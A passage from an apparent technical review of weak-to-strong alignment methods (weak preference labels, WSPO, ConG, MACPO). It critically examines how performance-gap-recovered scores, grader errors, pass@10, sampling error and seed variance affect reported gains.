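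Judges also tend to prefer longer answers, whether or not they are better. Suppose a model is compared with a reference on 100 prompts. It wins 42 of the 60 where its answer is longer and 12 of the 40 where its answer is shorter. Its raw win rate is 54%, but it wins 70% of the time with longer answers and 30% with shorter ones, so it would probably win about half if the answers were equally long. AlpacaEval 2 therefore also reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result at equal length. Arena-Hard has a style-controlled version that adjusts for features such as heavy formatting, but neither correction helps when a judge believes a false statement.

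### Small models as preference labellers

An aligned model can supervise by choosing between answers that other models wrote. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) used OPT-125M, a 2022 model with only 125 million parameters, as this kind of supervisor. Their dataset was HH-RLHF, a collection of dialogues in which crowd workers picked the more helpful or harmless of two replies.

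1. They fine-tuned OPT-125M on the preferred replies in one part of the data, then aligned it with DPO on the human choices.
2. For each pair in the other part, they hid the human choice and calculated a reward for both replies.
3. They marked the reply with the higher reward as better, fine-tuned a larger student on the marked replies, and then applied DPO to the pairs.

The reward comes from the small model itself:

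reward = β × log(probability of the reply after alignment / probability before alignment)

The ratio isolates what training changed, as in Feng and colleagues' transfer of reasoning. If DPO made a reply more probable, that reply presumably resembles the ones people preferred.

The baseline was a student of the same size trained on the human choices for the same pairs. A separate reward model scored the replies, and students trained on OPT-125M's labels matched or beat the baseline. This held for OPT students from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters and for 7B models from three other families. With GPT-4 as judge, the win rate against the baseline was close to 50% for all five students tested. But each comparison used 100 prompts and had a sampling error of about five percentage points, so a modest difference in either direction could have gone undetected.

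These results look much better than those of Burns and colleagues, whose students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap in reward modelling. But Burns and colleagues tested whether a student could predict people's choices, while Tao and Li scored the replies a student wrote. Tao and Li argue that human choices are too noisy to serve as the test. In one of their examples, a person asks which vegetables are healthiest. The crowd worker preferred a reply that only asked whether the person meant health benefits or nutrients, while OPT-125M preferred one that named kale and broccoli.

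OPT-125M agreed with the human choice on 60.6% of pairs, when a coin toss would give 50%. To find out how the disagreements mattered, Tao and Li trained OPT-1.3B on different parts of the data:

| Training pairs | Reward model's score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | about 2.2 |
| All weak labels | 4.84 |
| Only labels that match the human choice | 4.78 |
| Only labels that contradict it | 4.01 |

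Training only on weak labels that disagreed with the human labels still produced more than two thirds of the gain. Tao and Li take this as evidence that the weak labels are often good. The reward model agreed with OPT-125M on 44.3% of these pairs, but it agreed with the human more often. Another explanation fits the table at least as well: the replies in the dataset were much better than anything the untrained student wrote. Even the replies that OPT-125M rejected scored 4.39 on average, so fine-tuning on either reply in a pair would probably have helped.

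When OPT-125M and the human prefer different replies, the choice may also matter little. Tao and Li asked GPT-4 ten times which reply in each pair was better. On the pairs where the labels conflicted, its most frequent answer received 66% of the votes on average, close to the 62% expected from ten coin tosses. On pairs where the labels agreed, the figure was 84%. The weak labeller therefore seems to err mainly when the two replies are similar in quality, where a mistake matters less.

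The larger labellers OPT-1.3B and Llama-3-8B, trained in the same way, produced students about as good as OPT-125M's, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that label quality matters much to the student. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) also takes account of the labeller's confidence. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as labeller, its students scored 56.6% on average when a preference model compared them with models given ordinary fine-tuning, against 55.8% for students trained on plain weak labels and 53.9% for those trained on human labels.

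### Passing on the size of the preference

A label records which reply has the higher reward but not by how much. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, train the student on the ratio itself. Their method, WSPO, needs only a set of prompts with one answer each. It adjusts the student until alignment has changed the student's probability for each answer in proportion to the change in the weak model:

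loss = [γ × log(student after / student before) − log(weak after / weak before)]² / length of the answer

All four terms are probabilities of the same answer, and γ sets the size of the student's change. If alignment raised the weak model's log-probability for an answer by 0.5, the student's target is a rise of 0.5 when γ is 1 and a rise of 5 when γ is 0.1. The student did best with γ below 1, where its target change was larger than its supervisor's change.

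Zhu and colleagues first tested WSPO without a judge. They rewarded a 1.5B model for writing summaries between 20 and 30 tokens long, then used WSPO to transfer this preference to a 7B model. The 7B model stayed within the range about as well as one trained directly on the reward.

For chat, they aligned Qwen2-1.5B with DPO on UltraFeedback, a large set of rated answers, and transferred the change to Qwen2-7B. They did this once with the pretrained models, after fine-tuning them somewhat on conversations, and once with Alibaba's instruction-tuned versions. The baseline was the same 7B model trained directly on UltraFeedback with DPO.

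| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained 7B, fine-tuned on conversations | 11.54 | 5.30 |
| The same, direct DPO | 14.06 | 10.70 |
| The same, WSPO | 26.77 | 29.00 |
| Instruction-tuned 7B | 30.73 | 39.70 |
| The same, direct DPO | 32.10 | 39.30 |
| The same, WSPO | 47.04 | 49.60 |

The raw AlpacaEval 2 win rates after WSPO (26.68% and 48.32%) are almost the same as the length-controlled ones, so length doesn't explain the gains. The transfer didn't harm math performance either, as the instruction-tuned student scored 77.86% on GSM8K before WSPO and 77.94% after it.

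Zhu and colleagues say that the student amplifies its supervisor's alignment. On Arena-Hard, DPO raised the win rate of the instruction-tuned 1.5B supervisor by 1.6 points, from 2.40% to 4.00%, and the 7B student then gained 9.9 points. But a point is harder to gain near 0% than near 50%. The supervisor's odds of winning (wins divided by losses) rose by a factor of 1.7 and the student's by 1.5, so by this measure the student did not amplify the improvement. With the pretrained models, the factors were 2.9 and 7.3, which supports the claim.

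In one puzzling result from Zhu and colleagues, DPO did not improve a 0.5B model's own answers, but transferring the change DPO made to that model raised the 7B student's Arena-Hard score from 39.70% to 45.00%. They suggest that the small model had learned the preference but was too limited to act on it. This is possible, and would be useful in a weak supervisor. They don't claim to explain why amplification happens.

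### Using the ratio to write cleaner answers

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* uses the ratio while the weak model generates new answers, whereas WSPO applies it to existing ones. A weak model's ordinary answers contain a lot that is unrelated to its alignment, including habits and errors from before it was aligned. The paper's method, ConG, uses contrastive decoding to try to filter this material out word by word.

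At each position, the aligned weak model and its earlier version both give a probability for every possible next token. Contrastive decoding scores a token by

(1 − α) × log(probability after / probability before) + α × log(probability after)

With α at 1, this is ordinary decoding from the aligned model. Lower values give more weight to what alignment changed.

Suppose someone asks how to remove a wine stain, and the answer could begin with "Great", as in "Great question!", or with "Blot". Alignment lowered the probability of "Great" from 0.6 to 0.5 and raised that of "Blot" from 0.1 to 0.3, so the aligned model would still start with "Great" most often. With α at 0.5, the score is equivalent to the probability after alignment divided by the square root of the probability before alignment. "Great" scores 0.65 and "Blot" scores 0.95, so the answer begins with "Blot".

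ConG excludes any token with less than a tenth of the probability of the aligned model's most likely token. Without this limit, a nonsensical token whose probability rose from 0.000001 to 0.001 would score 1.0, higher than both words.

The student then learns in two stages. It first trains on the contrastive answers by ordinary fine-tuning. Next, it answers the same prompts itself, and DPO teaches it to prefer the weak model's contrastive answers to its own, because the contrastive answers should have the higher reward according to the ratio. The paper's proof that contrastive decoding raises the expected reward drops an exponent α partway through, so it covers a slightly different rule. In the paper's measurements, however, the reward did rise as α fell.

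The supervisors were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, and their students were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct. The prompts came from UltraFeedback. In the table, "AE" is AlpacaEval 2 and "AH" is Arena-Hard with style control:

| | Qwen, AE raw | Qwen, AE length-controlled | Qwen, AH | Llama, AE raw | Llama, AE length-controlled | Llama, AH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor, aligned | 34.9 | 29.4 | 42.4 | 34.8 | 31.4 | 29.8 |
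| Student before weak training | 30.2 | 32.3 | 38.3 | 28.1 | 28.1 | 24.7 |
| Naive, supervisor before alignment | 17.2 | 17.8 | 27.4 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| Naive, aligned supervisor | 31.0 | 33.0 | 38.9 | 28.8 | 28.7 | 25.3 |
| Weak preference labels (Tao and Li) | 38.7 | 36.8 | 46.5 | 32.1 | 30.8 | 33.5 |
| ConG, first stage | 43.1 | 38.7 | 52.4 | 34.3 | 33.7 | 39.6 |
| ConG, both stages | 51.9 | 43.0 | 54.5 | 41.2 | 38.3 | 43.6 |

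Naive training on the aligned supervisor's answers gained less than one point anywhere. The first stage of ConG used the same kind of training, but on contrastive answers. On the controlled measures, it scored 5 to 14 points higher than naive training, which is good evidence that contrastive decoding matters. The second stage added another 2 to 5 points.

Part of the raw improvement comes from longer responses. On AlpacaEval 2, the Qwen student beat the naive one by 20.9 points in raw win rate, but by 10.0 points after length control. For Llama, the difference shrank less, from 12.4 to 9.6 points.

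The supervisors were also less weak than their size suggests. After alignment, the Llama supervisor beat its untrained student on all three measures in the table, and the Qwen supervisor beat its untrained student on two. After training, however, both students were much better than their supervisors.

ConG's transfer step needs neither human feedback nor an explicit reward model, as the paper claims, but the supervisor's own alignment did use a reward model. For each prompt, an 8B reward model, about the size of the strong student, ranked five of the supervisor's answers, and DPO then trained the supervisor on the best and worst of them.

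When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4 as the judge, the scores fell by several points but the ranking of the methods stayed the same. The length-controlled result for Qwen was 37.6% with ConG and 28.0% with naive training. Human raters produced the same ranking in a smaller check. ConG also preserved other abilities better than naive training. The Qwen student's GSM8K score fell from 80.44% to 75.28% with naive training, but only to 80.21% with ConG.

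The supervisor and student don't have to come from the same model family. The Llama student did slightly better when supervised by the Qwen model instead of the Llama one, scoring 39.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. A smaller difference in size between supervisor and student generally helped, as did a value of α between 0.3 and 0.5.

In this comparison, WSPO lowered the Qwen student's score from 32.3% to 18.6%, although Zhu and colleagues had reported a large gain for a similar model. The training text probably explains the difference. Zhu and colleagues used answers from UltraFeedback, while the ConG experiments replaced them with answers sampled from the weak model, which *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* acknowledges lowers WSPO's performance. The result isn't a fair measure of the original method, but it suggests that WSPO depends on good answers from a source other than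 the weak model. The ratio itself remains useful, and *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies it to mathematics and code.

### Supervisors that learn from their student

All these methods keep the supervisor fixed while the student improves. *MACPO* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the models teach one another. The student was Llama2-70b, and the three supervisors were Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b.

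The supervisors first learned from human-approved answers, and the student learned from the supervisors' answers to other questions. The researchers also gave each model a bad twin. The supervisors' twins learned from answers that people had rejected, and the student's twin learned from what the supervisors' twins wrote. Each round then builds preference pairs for every model:

- For the student, the better answer comes from a supervisor. With three to choose from, the method takes the one the student finds most probable.
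- For a supervisor, the better answer comes from the student.
- The worse answer always comes from the model's own bad twin.

Each model trains on its pairs with DPO, combined with ordinary training on the better answers. The improved models then write the answers for the next round. Lyu and colleagues reason that a model learns more when the good answer in a pair is one it wouldn't have written itself and the bad answer is one it might well have written.

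The main judge was a reward model with 6.9 billion parameters. Its scores for the student on helpfulness and harmlessness in HH-RLHF, and on a second safety dataset, were:

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive weak fine-tuning | 38.30 | 58.49 | 51.44 |
| With confidence loss | 37.09 | 59.29 | 50.83 |
| MACPO, round 1 | 58.06 | 59.20 | 61.16 |
| MACPO, round 2 | 69.08 | 69.55 | 63.43 |
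| MACPO, round 3 | 69.81 | 70.25 | 63.49 |

GPT-4 and human raters agreed with the judge model, which was no larger than the supervisors and might have missed faults in a 70B model's answers. GPT-4 preferred MACPO's answers on 89% of the helpfulness prompts and the naive student's on 2%. Human raters preferred MACPO to the student trained with the confidence loss by 91% to 3% on helpfulness and 69% to 14% on harmlessness.

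The exchange between models seems to matter. With a single supervisor, the student began to get worse after the second round. When the student used its own good answers instead of the supervisors', it began to get worse at the second round. Results also fell when the supervisors were frozen, and when the bad answers came from the supervisors' twins instead of the student.

The comparison with naive training is harder to interpret because MACPO uses more human information. The supervisors' bad twins learned from answers that people had rejected and passed what they learned on to the student's twin, whereas naive training doesn't use rejected answers. Training a student by DPO on the supervisors' good and bad answers, with no further rounds, would show how much the exchange between student and supervisors adds beyond the benefit of this extra information.

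### Why PGR is rare in chat experiments

Calculating PGR requires a strong ceiling, but chat has no set of correct answers to train one on. The nearest equivalent is a student trained on human or other trusted preferences, and that student may not be very good. In Tao and Li's experiments, students trained on weak labels matched or beat those trained on human labels, so PGR would be 100% or more even though the weak labeller agreed with people only three times in five.

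The WSPO results show how misleading PGR can be. On Arena-Hard, the aligned 1.5B supervisor scored 4.00% and the instruction-tuned 7B student scored 39.30% after direct DPO. Using these scores as the floor and ceiling, WSPO's 49.60% would give a PGR of 129%. But the student scored 39.70% before any weak training, which would already give a PGR of 101%.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports PGR for text generation, with the strong model trained on trusted preferences as the ceiling. Its method, which combines three weak supervisors, raised PGR from 23.32% with naive training to 52.79% on test data similar to the training data. On unfamiliar data, its win rate was on average 2.7% higher in relative terms than the best alternative's, and its PGR was 32.8% higher. The gap between supervisor and ceiling must have been narrow for such a small gain in win rate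 to produce such a large gain in PGR.

A ceiling is easier to define if the student only has to choose between answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports PGR for chat preferences, mathematics and code. Anthropic had nine copies of its model Claude search in parallel for better weak-to-strong methods. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and every task had two possible answers. The student had to pick the better of two replies on chat data, and judge whether a solution was correct in mathematics and code.

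The methods Claude developed on the chat data reached a PGR of 97%, compared with 23% for methods that human researchers had tuned for a week, according to a secondary account, NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Claude Achieves 97% Success Rate in Automated AI Alignment Research*. Claude was searching for methods that raised PGR on this task, so transfer to other subjects is a better test. Anthropic reports that the best method, without further development, recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in code. These figures measure how well the student recognises correct solutions, so they aren't comparable with the final-answer scores of students that wrote their own solutions.

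The methods did not carry over to a larger model. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains disappeared in production, and NeuronFeed reports no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.

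## How the reported gain changes with the definition of a correct answer

Mathematics is easier to score than chat, but researchers still have to decide whether the reasoning steps count, how many attempts a student gets, which problems to test it on and how the scoring program recognises an answer. These choices can change the size of a reported gain and sometimes which student scores higher.

### Right answers with faulty steps

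Yang and colleagues scored the solutions that passed their agreement filter in two ways. A program checked the final answers. GPT-4o then read up to 1,000 solutions from each set, and a solution passed only if GPT-4o found no error in any step. The table gives the GSM8K results in per cent, along with the score of the student trained on each set:

| Supervisor and source of the solutions | Right final answer | No faulty step | Student's score |
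|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b, supervisor's solutions | 89.82 | 72.5 | 53.68 |
| Gemma-2b, supervisor's solutions | 87.97 | 73.1 | 42.91 |
| Gemma-2b, strong model's own | 87.97 | 73.8 | 59.21 |
| Llama2-7b, strong model's own | 89.82 | 76.5 | 61.71 |
| Mistral-7b, strong model's own | 92.38 | 77.9 | 65.43 |
| Mistral-7b, supervisor's solutions | 92.38 | 80.1 | 65.96 |

In the first row, nearly 90% of the final answers are right, but only 72.5% of the solutions are free of errors. An error-free solution should end in the right answer, so about one in five right answers came from a solution with at least one faulty step.

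These ratings are uncertain. The prompt gave GPT-4o the question and the solution but no reference solution, so GPT-4o had to work out what was right itself. The prompt also requested the misunderstandings "that led to the incorrect solution" before asking whether the solution was incorrect, which encourages false alarms. GPT-4o could report about 72% of solutions as clean if 85% were clean and it wrongly faulted 15% of those, or if only 59% were clean and it missed a third of the faulty ones.

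In the MATH experiment with Mistral-7b, 25.25% of the strong model's solutions had the right final answer, but GPT-4o passed 25.6% as free of errors. This looks odd because a solution free of errors should have the right final answer. GPT-4o checked only half of the 2,000 solutions, so chance could explain the difference. It may also have passed some solutions with wrong answers.

GPT-4o is more reliable when it has a reference to compare with. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared its judgments with those of human markers on 1,000 examples and measured a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In that test, GPT-4o only had to decide whether a final answer matched the reference. Yang and colleagues do not describe a similar check of its step ratings. Human step labels also contain errors. In *Checking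 the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong.

The step ratings cover only training data, so we don't know what the students' performance gap recovered (PGR) would be if every step had to be correct. It would stay the same if the supervisor, student and ceiling model all had fully correct steps in the same share of their correct answers, because that share would cancel out of the fraction. If the share were instead 80% for the supervisor, Gemma-2b, and its best GSM8K student, but 90% for the ceiling model, which learned from correct reference solutions, the student's PGR would fall from 74.7% to about 63%.

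### Whether cleaner steps train better students

In Yang and colleagues' GSM8K results, the set with more clean solutions trained the better student for each of the three supervisors, though with Mistral-7b the difference was only half a point. These results hardly support their remark that data with fewer correct steps sometimes trained better students, which they call counterintuitive. On MATH, the only exception was Mistral-7b, whose own solutions were faultier than the strong model's but trained a student that solved six more test questions.

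The pattern does appear across supervisors. Llama2-7b's solutions were slightly faultier than Gemma-2b's (72.5% clean against 73.1%), yet the student trained on them scored almost 11 points higher. The difference in cleanliness is well within sampling error, so the safer conclusion is that equally clean data produced very different students. Llama2-7b also solved more problems than Gemma-2b, so the filter could keep more of its solutions.

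The students' scores in the two Gemma-2b rows are 16 points apart, even though both datasets cover the same questions, have the same final answers and have almost equal clean shares. The amount of data therefore can't explain the difference. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from solutions that resemble its own writing, a resemblance that neither way of scoring the data would detect.

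Bansal and colleagues had a clearer case of faultier data producing better students. Students did better when trained on the more numerous solutions from a smaller Gemma2 model, even though these included more false positives. Step accuracy therefore seems to be one of several useful properties of training data. Yang and colleagues also tried supervising individual steps in early experiments, but the steps contained so many errors that the improvement was limited.

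### One answer or any of ten

The main scores of Yang and colleagues come from greedy decoding, in which the student always writes the most probable next token and so gives one answer per question. They also let each student answer ten times with some randomness and counted a question as solved if any answer was right (pass@10). With Gemma-2b as supervisor, this changes the ranking:

| Student trained on | GSM8K, one answer | GSM8K, any of ten | MATH, one answer | MATH, any of ten |
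|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's solutions | 45.03 | 71.49 | 10.8 | 34.2 |
| Strong model's own | 60.12 | 80.14 | 15.6 | 31.6 |
| Both | 56.03 | 85.14 | 14.2 | 38.4 |

(The paper's list of pass@10 scores appears to have the labels of Gemma-2b and Mistral-7b the wrong way round for MATH. The MATH figures here are the ones whose single-answer scores match Gemma-2b's elsewhere in the paper.)

On GSM8K, the student trained on the strong model's own solutions leads by 4 points when scored on a single answer but trails by 5 points on pass@10, which counts a problem as solved if any of ten answers is correct. On MATH, the student trained this way ranks first on single-answer accuracy and last on pass@10. In four of the six combinations of supervisor and dataset, the student with the highest single-answer score does not have the highest pass@10.

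Variety in a student's answers can produce such a reversal. Suppose two students attempt 100 problems. The first solves the same 60 on every attempt, so it scores 60 however many attempts it gets. The second can solve 85, but succeeds on each of them only two times out of three. It averages about 57 with one attempt and reaches almost 85 with ten.

The real students differ in a similar way. The student trained on both sets of solutions saw two ways of writing up each problem, and its own solutions varied more. Yang and colleagues measured this variety only when Llama2-7b was the supervisor, so the same effect with Gemma-2b is an inference. Their measure also counts two solutions as different if the wording differs enough, even when the method is the same.

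Pass@10 makes lucky answers more of a problem. A student with a 2% chance per attempt of reaching the right answer through faulty reasoning has an 18% chance of doing it at least once in ten attempts. Some of the jump from 10.8% to 34.2% on MATH could come from this, and only checking the reasoning steps would show how much.

A PGR calculated from single answers doesn't apply to pass@10. The student trained on both sets has a pass@10 of 85.14% on GSM8K. Comparing that score with the single-answer floor and ceiling would give a PGR of 128%, mostly because the student had nine extra attempts. Calculating PGR for pass@10 would require pass@10 scores for the supervisor and the ceiling model, which Yang and colleagues don't report.

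Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested published reasoning models and also found gains that depended on the number of attempts. DeepScaleR, a 1.5B model trained by reinforcement learning, beat its starting model on AIME 2024 by 9.0 points with one attempt and by 0.2 points with ten. S1.1-7B, a model fine-tuned on reasoning traces, gained 5.7 points with one attempt and 13.5 with ten. (AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so these differences are rough.)

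Pass@10 overstates the student's ability for someone who will read only one answer. It is more relevant when a vote, a reward model or further training can use the correct solutions among the ten samples.

### How many questions a PGR rests on

In Shi and colleagues' GSM8K experiment with Llama 3, the supervisor scored 74.80% and the ceiling model scored 80.36%, a gap of 5.56 points, or 73 of the 1,319 test questions.

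Any test score would come out slightly differently with another set of similar questions. The standard error measures the typical size of this difference:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of questions solved and n is the number of questions. For a score of 80% on 1,319 questions, it is 1.1 points. PGR divides every difference by the gap, so an error of 1.1 points in the student's score becomes 1.1 / 5.56, or about 20 points of PGR.

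The same calculation gives very different results for other experiments. The last column assumes a student that scores at the ceiling:

| Experiment | Gap, in questions | PGR points per question | PGR points per standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma-2b and Llama2-70b | 617 | 0.2 | 3 |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek | 360 | 0.3 | 4 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 73 | 1.4 | 20 |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 47 | 2.1 | 22 |
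| MATH, DeepSeek | 41 | 2.4 | 22 |
| MATH, Mistral-7b and Llama2-70b | 21 | 4.8 | 41 |

The naive Llama 3 student's PGR of 7.19% on GSM8K reflects a difference of about five questions. The standard error is about 20 points, so the result is compatible with no recovery and with recovery of a quarter of the gap. The two-stage method raises the PGR to 120.50%, a difference of 83 questions, which is much less likely to be due to chance.

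The floor and ceiling also have sampling errors, so the uncertainty in PGR can be larger than the table indicates. But all three models answer the same questions, so an unusually easy set would raise all three scores. Published totals don't show how far these effects offset each other. Researchers could find out by repeatedly drawing random sets of questions from the test, with replacement, and recalculating PGR for each set.

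### Scores above the ceiling

A PGR above 100% could be due to chance. The best Llama 3 student beat the ceiling model on GSM8K by 15 questions. If there were 200 questions that one of the two models solved and the other didn't, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 14.

A student's advantage over the strong ceiling might also be real. Yang and colleagues describe the ceiling as the most the strong model can achieve with the correct solutions in its half of the data, but it is the score from only one way of training on those solutions. Different training settings or longer solutions to the same problems might raise it. Shi and colleagues trained their students on solutions written by models. These may include steps that the reference solutions leave out, which would make them easier to learn from even though some are wrong.

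PGR depends heavily on how well the ceiling model was trained. If better training had raised the Llama 3 ceiling on GSM8K to 85%, the same student, with 81.50% accuracy, would have a PGR of 66% instead of 120.50%.

The ceiling therefore doesn't limit the student's ability or its score. It does let us compare weak solutions with correct ones as training data under a particular set of conditions. When PGR exceeds 100% by more than chance, the weak data was the better training material under those conditions.

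### The same students on a larger test

Shi and colleagues were aware that 500 problems might be too few, so they retested their DeepSeek models on a larger set, which they call MATH5000. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| | MATH500 | PGR | MATH5000 | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak floor | 11.4 | 0 | 9.34 | 0 |
| Strong ceiling | 19.6 | 100 | 20.12 | 100 |
| Stage one, 30% threshold | 21.2 | 119.51 | 19.96 | 98.52 |
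| Stage one, 40% threshold | 19.6 | 100.00 | 17.58 | 76.44 |
| Stage one, 50% threshold | 17.6 | 75.61 | 16.84 | 69.57 |
| Stage two, 30% then 30% | 21.4 | 121.95 | 21.30 | 110.95 |
| Stage two, 30% then 40% | 21.8 | 126.83 | 20.90 | 107.24 |
| Stage two, 50% then 40% | 20.6 | 112.20 | 20.50 | 103.53 |

With a 40% threshold, the student matched the ceiling on MATH500, but on the larger set it recovered only 76.44% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. Its lead over the supervisor was nearly the same on both, at 8.20 points on MATH500 and 8.24 on the larger set, but the gap was 8.20 points on MATH500 and 10.78 on the larger set.

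The student's PGR fell on the larger set because its own score dropped by two points while the ceiling rose by half a point. Shi and colleagues attribute the lower PGRs to the supervisor's lower score, but a lower supervisor score raises the PGR of any student below the ceiling. With the supervisor's old score of 11.4%, the student would have recovered only 71% of the gap.

PGR fell in 12 of the 13 threshold settings retested on the larger set. Seven had exceeded 100% on MATH500, but only three did on the larger set. MATH500 identified good settings fairly well, since its top two were also the top two on the larger set, but it was less reliable for the size of the gain. The paper nevertheless concludes that MATH500 is reliable for measuring PGR.

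The larger test supports the second stage more clearly than MATH500 did. Nine of the ten second-stage students beat the first-stage student they built on, compared with eight on MATH500. The best second stage added 3.66 points when the first threshold was 50%. That is 183 questions if the set has 5,000, far too many to be due to chance.

This test may overlap with the training data. The students trained on a random half of the MATH problems outside MATH500, and those problems include 4,500 of the original 5,000 test problems. If MATH5000 is the original test set, the strong models had probably trained on about 2,250 of its questions, and the ceiling model had also trained on the correct solutions to them. Shi and colleagues describe the set as untrained, so they may have removed these problems, but they don't explain how. The ceiling rose by only half a point, so any overlap probably had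 little effect on it.

### Thresholds chosen by test score

Shi and colleagues do not describe a separate validation set for choosing their confidence thresholds. Their headline figures are the highest of 20 to 24 test scores in each setting, while naive training and the ceiling had only one each.

An average over all the second-stage runs in their appendix removes part of this advantage:

| | PGR, naive | PGR, average second-stage run | PGR, best run |
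|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 7% | 104% | 121% |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 36% | 86% | 121% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek | 51% | 84% | 90% |
| MATH, DeepSeek | 66% | 101% | 127% |

The average run still beats naive training by a wide margin, so the method's benefit doesn't depend on picking the best threshold, though the claim that it goes well beyond the ceiling mostly does. The averages may be too low because they include some thresholds that a careful researcher would have avoided, or too high because the second-stage runs build on a few first thresholds that the researchers had already selected.

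It would be fairer to choose a threshold on one set of problems and report the score on another. The two MATH tests allow a rough version of this for DeepSeek. The setting that scored best on MATH500 had a PGR of 126.83% there and 107.24% on the larger set. Shi and colleagues don't give the naive student's score on the larger set, so the method's gain over naive training there is unknown.

### When the grader misses a right answer

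A program that compares final answers has to find the answer in the student's text and recognise it even if its notation differs from the reference answer's. Huang and colleagues tested three widely used rule-based graders on solutions by a 32B reasoning model. When the graders accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time. But they accepted only 86% of the right answers on average, and as few as 78% on the hardest set of mathematics problems. One cause of these wrong rejections is a difference in units, since a simple rule may not recognise 180 minutes as 3 hours.

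Different settings of the same grading software can produce different grades. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which four grader configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. The audit tested only rewrites, so these figures don't give error rates for ordinary student answers. Gupta and Joshi also cite evidence that the method of extracting the answer can change MATH scores by up to 10 points, which is more than the gap between supervisor and ceiling in either of Shi and colleagues' MATH experiments.

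The software can also misread the reference answer. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes preventing this by putting the reference in the same marked box as a MATH answer before comparing the two.

These errors should matter less for GSM8K, where the answers are plain numbers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares rule-based and language-model graders and finds that the choice matters most when answers are hard to verify. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), which covers many subjects besides mathematics, a rule-based grader accepted only 22.2% of the answers that a Gemini model judged correct. Lists and text strings were among the worst cases.

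A grader that misses the same share of right answers from every model leaves PGR unchanged. But the ceiling model learns the format of the reference solutions while the student learns its supervisor's, so a grader may miss more right answers from one than from the other. Suppose the student and the ceiling model both solve 35% of the problems and the supervisor solves 25%, so the true PGR is 100%. If the grader recognises 98% of the right answers from the supervisor and the ceiling model but only 90% of the student's, the measured PGR is 71%.

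Format could also account for part of an apparent gain from filtering. Shi and colleagues discarded responses that gave no valid answer or lacked written reasoning, at least when they filtered for the second stage. If they also did this in the first stage, students trained on the filtered responses may have learned to present their answers more consistently. That might help explain why the Llama 3 student gained so much on GSM8K from the loosest threshold, though not why it gained nothing on MATH. Counting the test solutions in which the program found no answer would help settle this.

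### Variation between runs

A model's score can change when the same test is repeated. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and up to 13 on AMC. The two-question lead over the ceiling that Yuan and colleagues found on AMC is well within this range.

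MATH500 scores were usually steadier. Across three tests of each model, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) was mostly below 2 points, but it reached 5.5 for one pretrained model and 6.5 for a small model trained by reinforcement learning. Three tests give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

Other details of the test also affect scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that one 1.5B model's AIME score differed by up to 8 points between computer clusters, even when averaged over several seeds. S1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one testing program and 17.7% with another, while a second model scored 26.6% with both. Leaving out a model's usual chat format lowered scores, especially for instruction-tuned models, and so did tightly limiting solution length.

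Some published gains disappeared when models were retested under uniform conditions. The Open-RS models, trained from a 1.5B DeepSeek model by reinforcement learning, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points. In the retest, they scored 28.9% to 31.3% on AIME 2024, against 28.7% for their starting model, with standard deviations of about 5 to 8 points. DeepScaleR's improvement held up, and so did most gains from fine-tuning on larger models' reasoning traces.

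Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for small tests. Averaging over many attempts, as Feng and colleagues did on AIME, removes most of the randomness in the answers, but not the uncertainty from having so few problems.

Yang et al. and Shi et al. mostly avoided randomness in the answers by using greedy decoding, but training still involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) measured this by training several 7B models that differed only in their seed. It recommends attributing an improvement to a change in the data or settings only if the improvement is larger than the variation between seeds.

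Fine-tuning results can also vary widely with the random seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs of the same recipe for reasoning in Greek averaged 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a set of tests. The seed made more difference than any change to the data or recipe. Formatting probably explains part of the gap, because the worst run left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two.

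The Greek experiment used a different kind of model and task, so its figures don't transfer directly to weak-to-strong training in mathematics. But Yang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues give only one score for each setting and don't measure how much it would change if they trained the student again. The gain of 31 points with Gemma-2b on GSM8K is too large for such variation to explain. In Shi and colleagues' second stage, the best runs added between 0.6 and 1.8 points to the first stage's score. Distinguishing gains of that size from the effect of the random seed would require several training runs per setting.

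## How much of the gain the strong model could reach without the weak data

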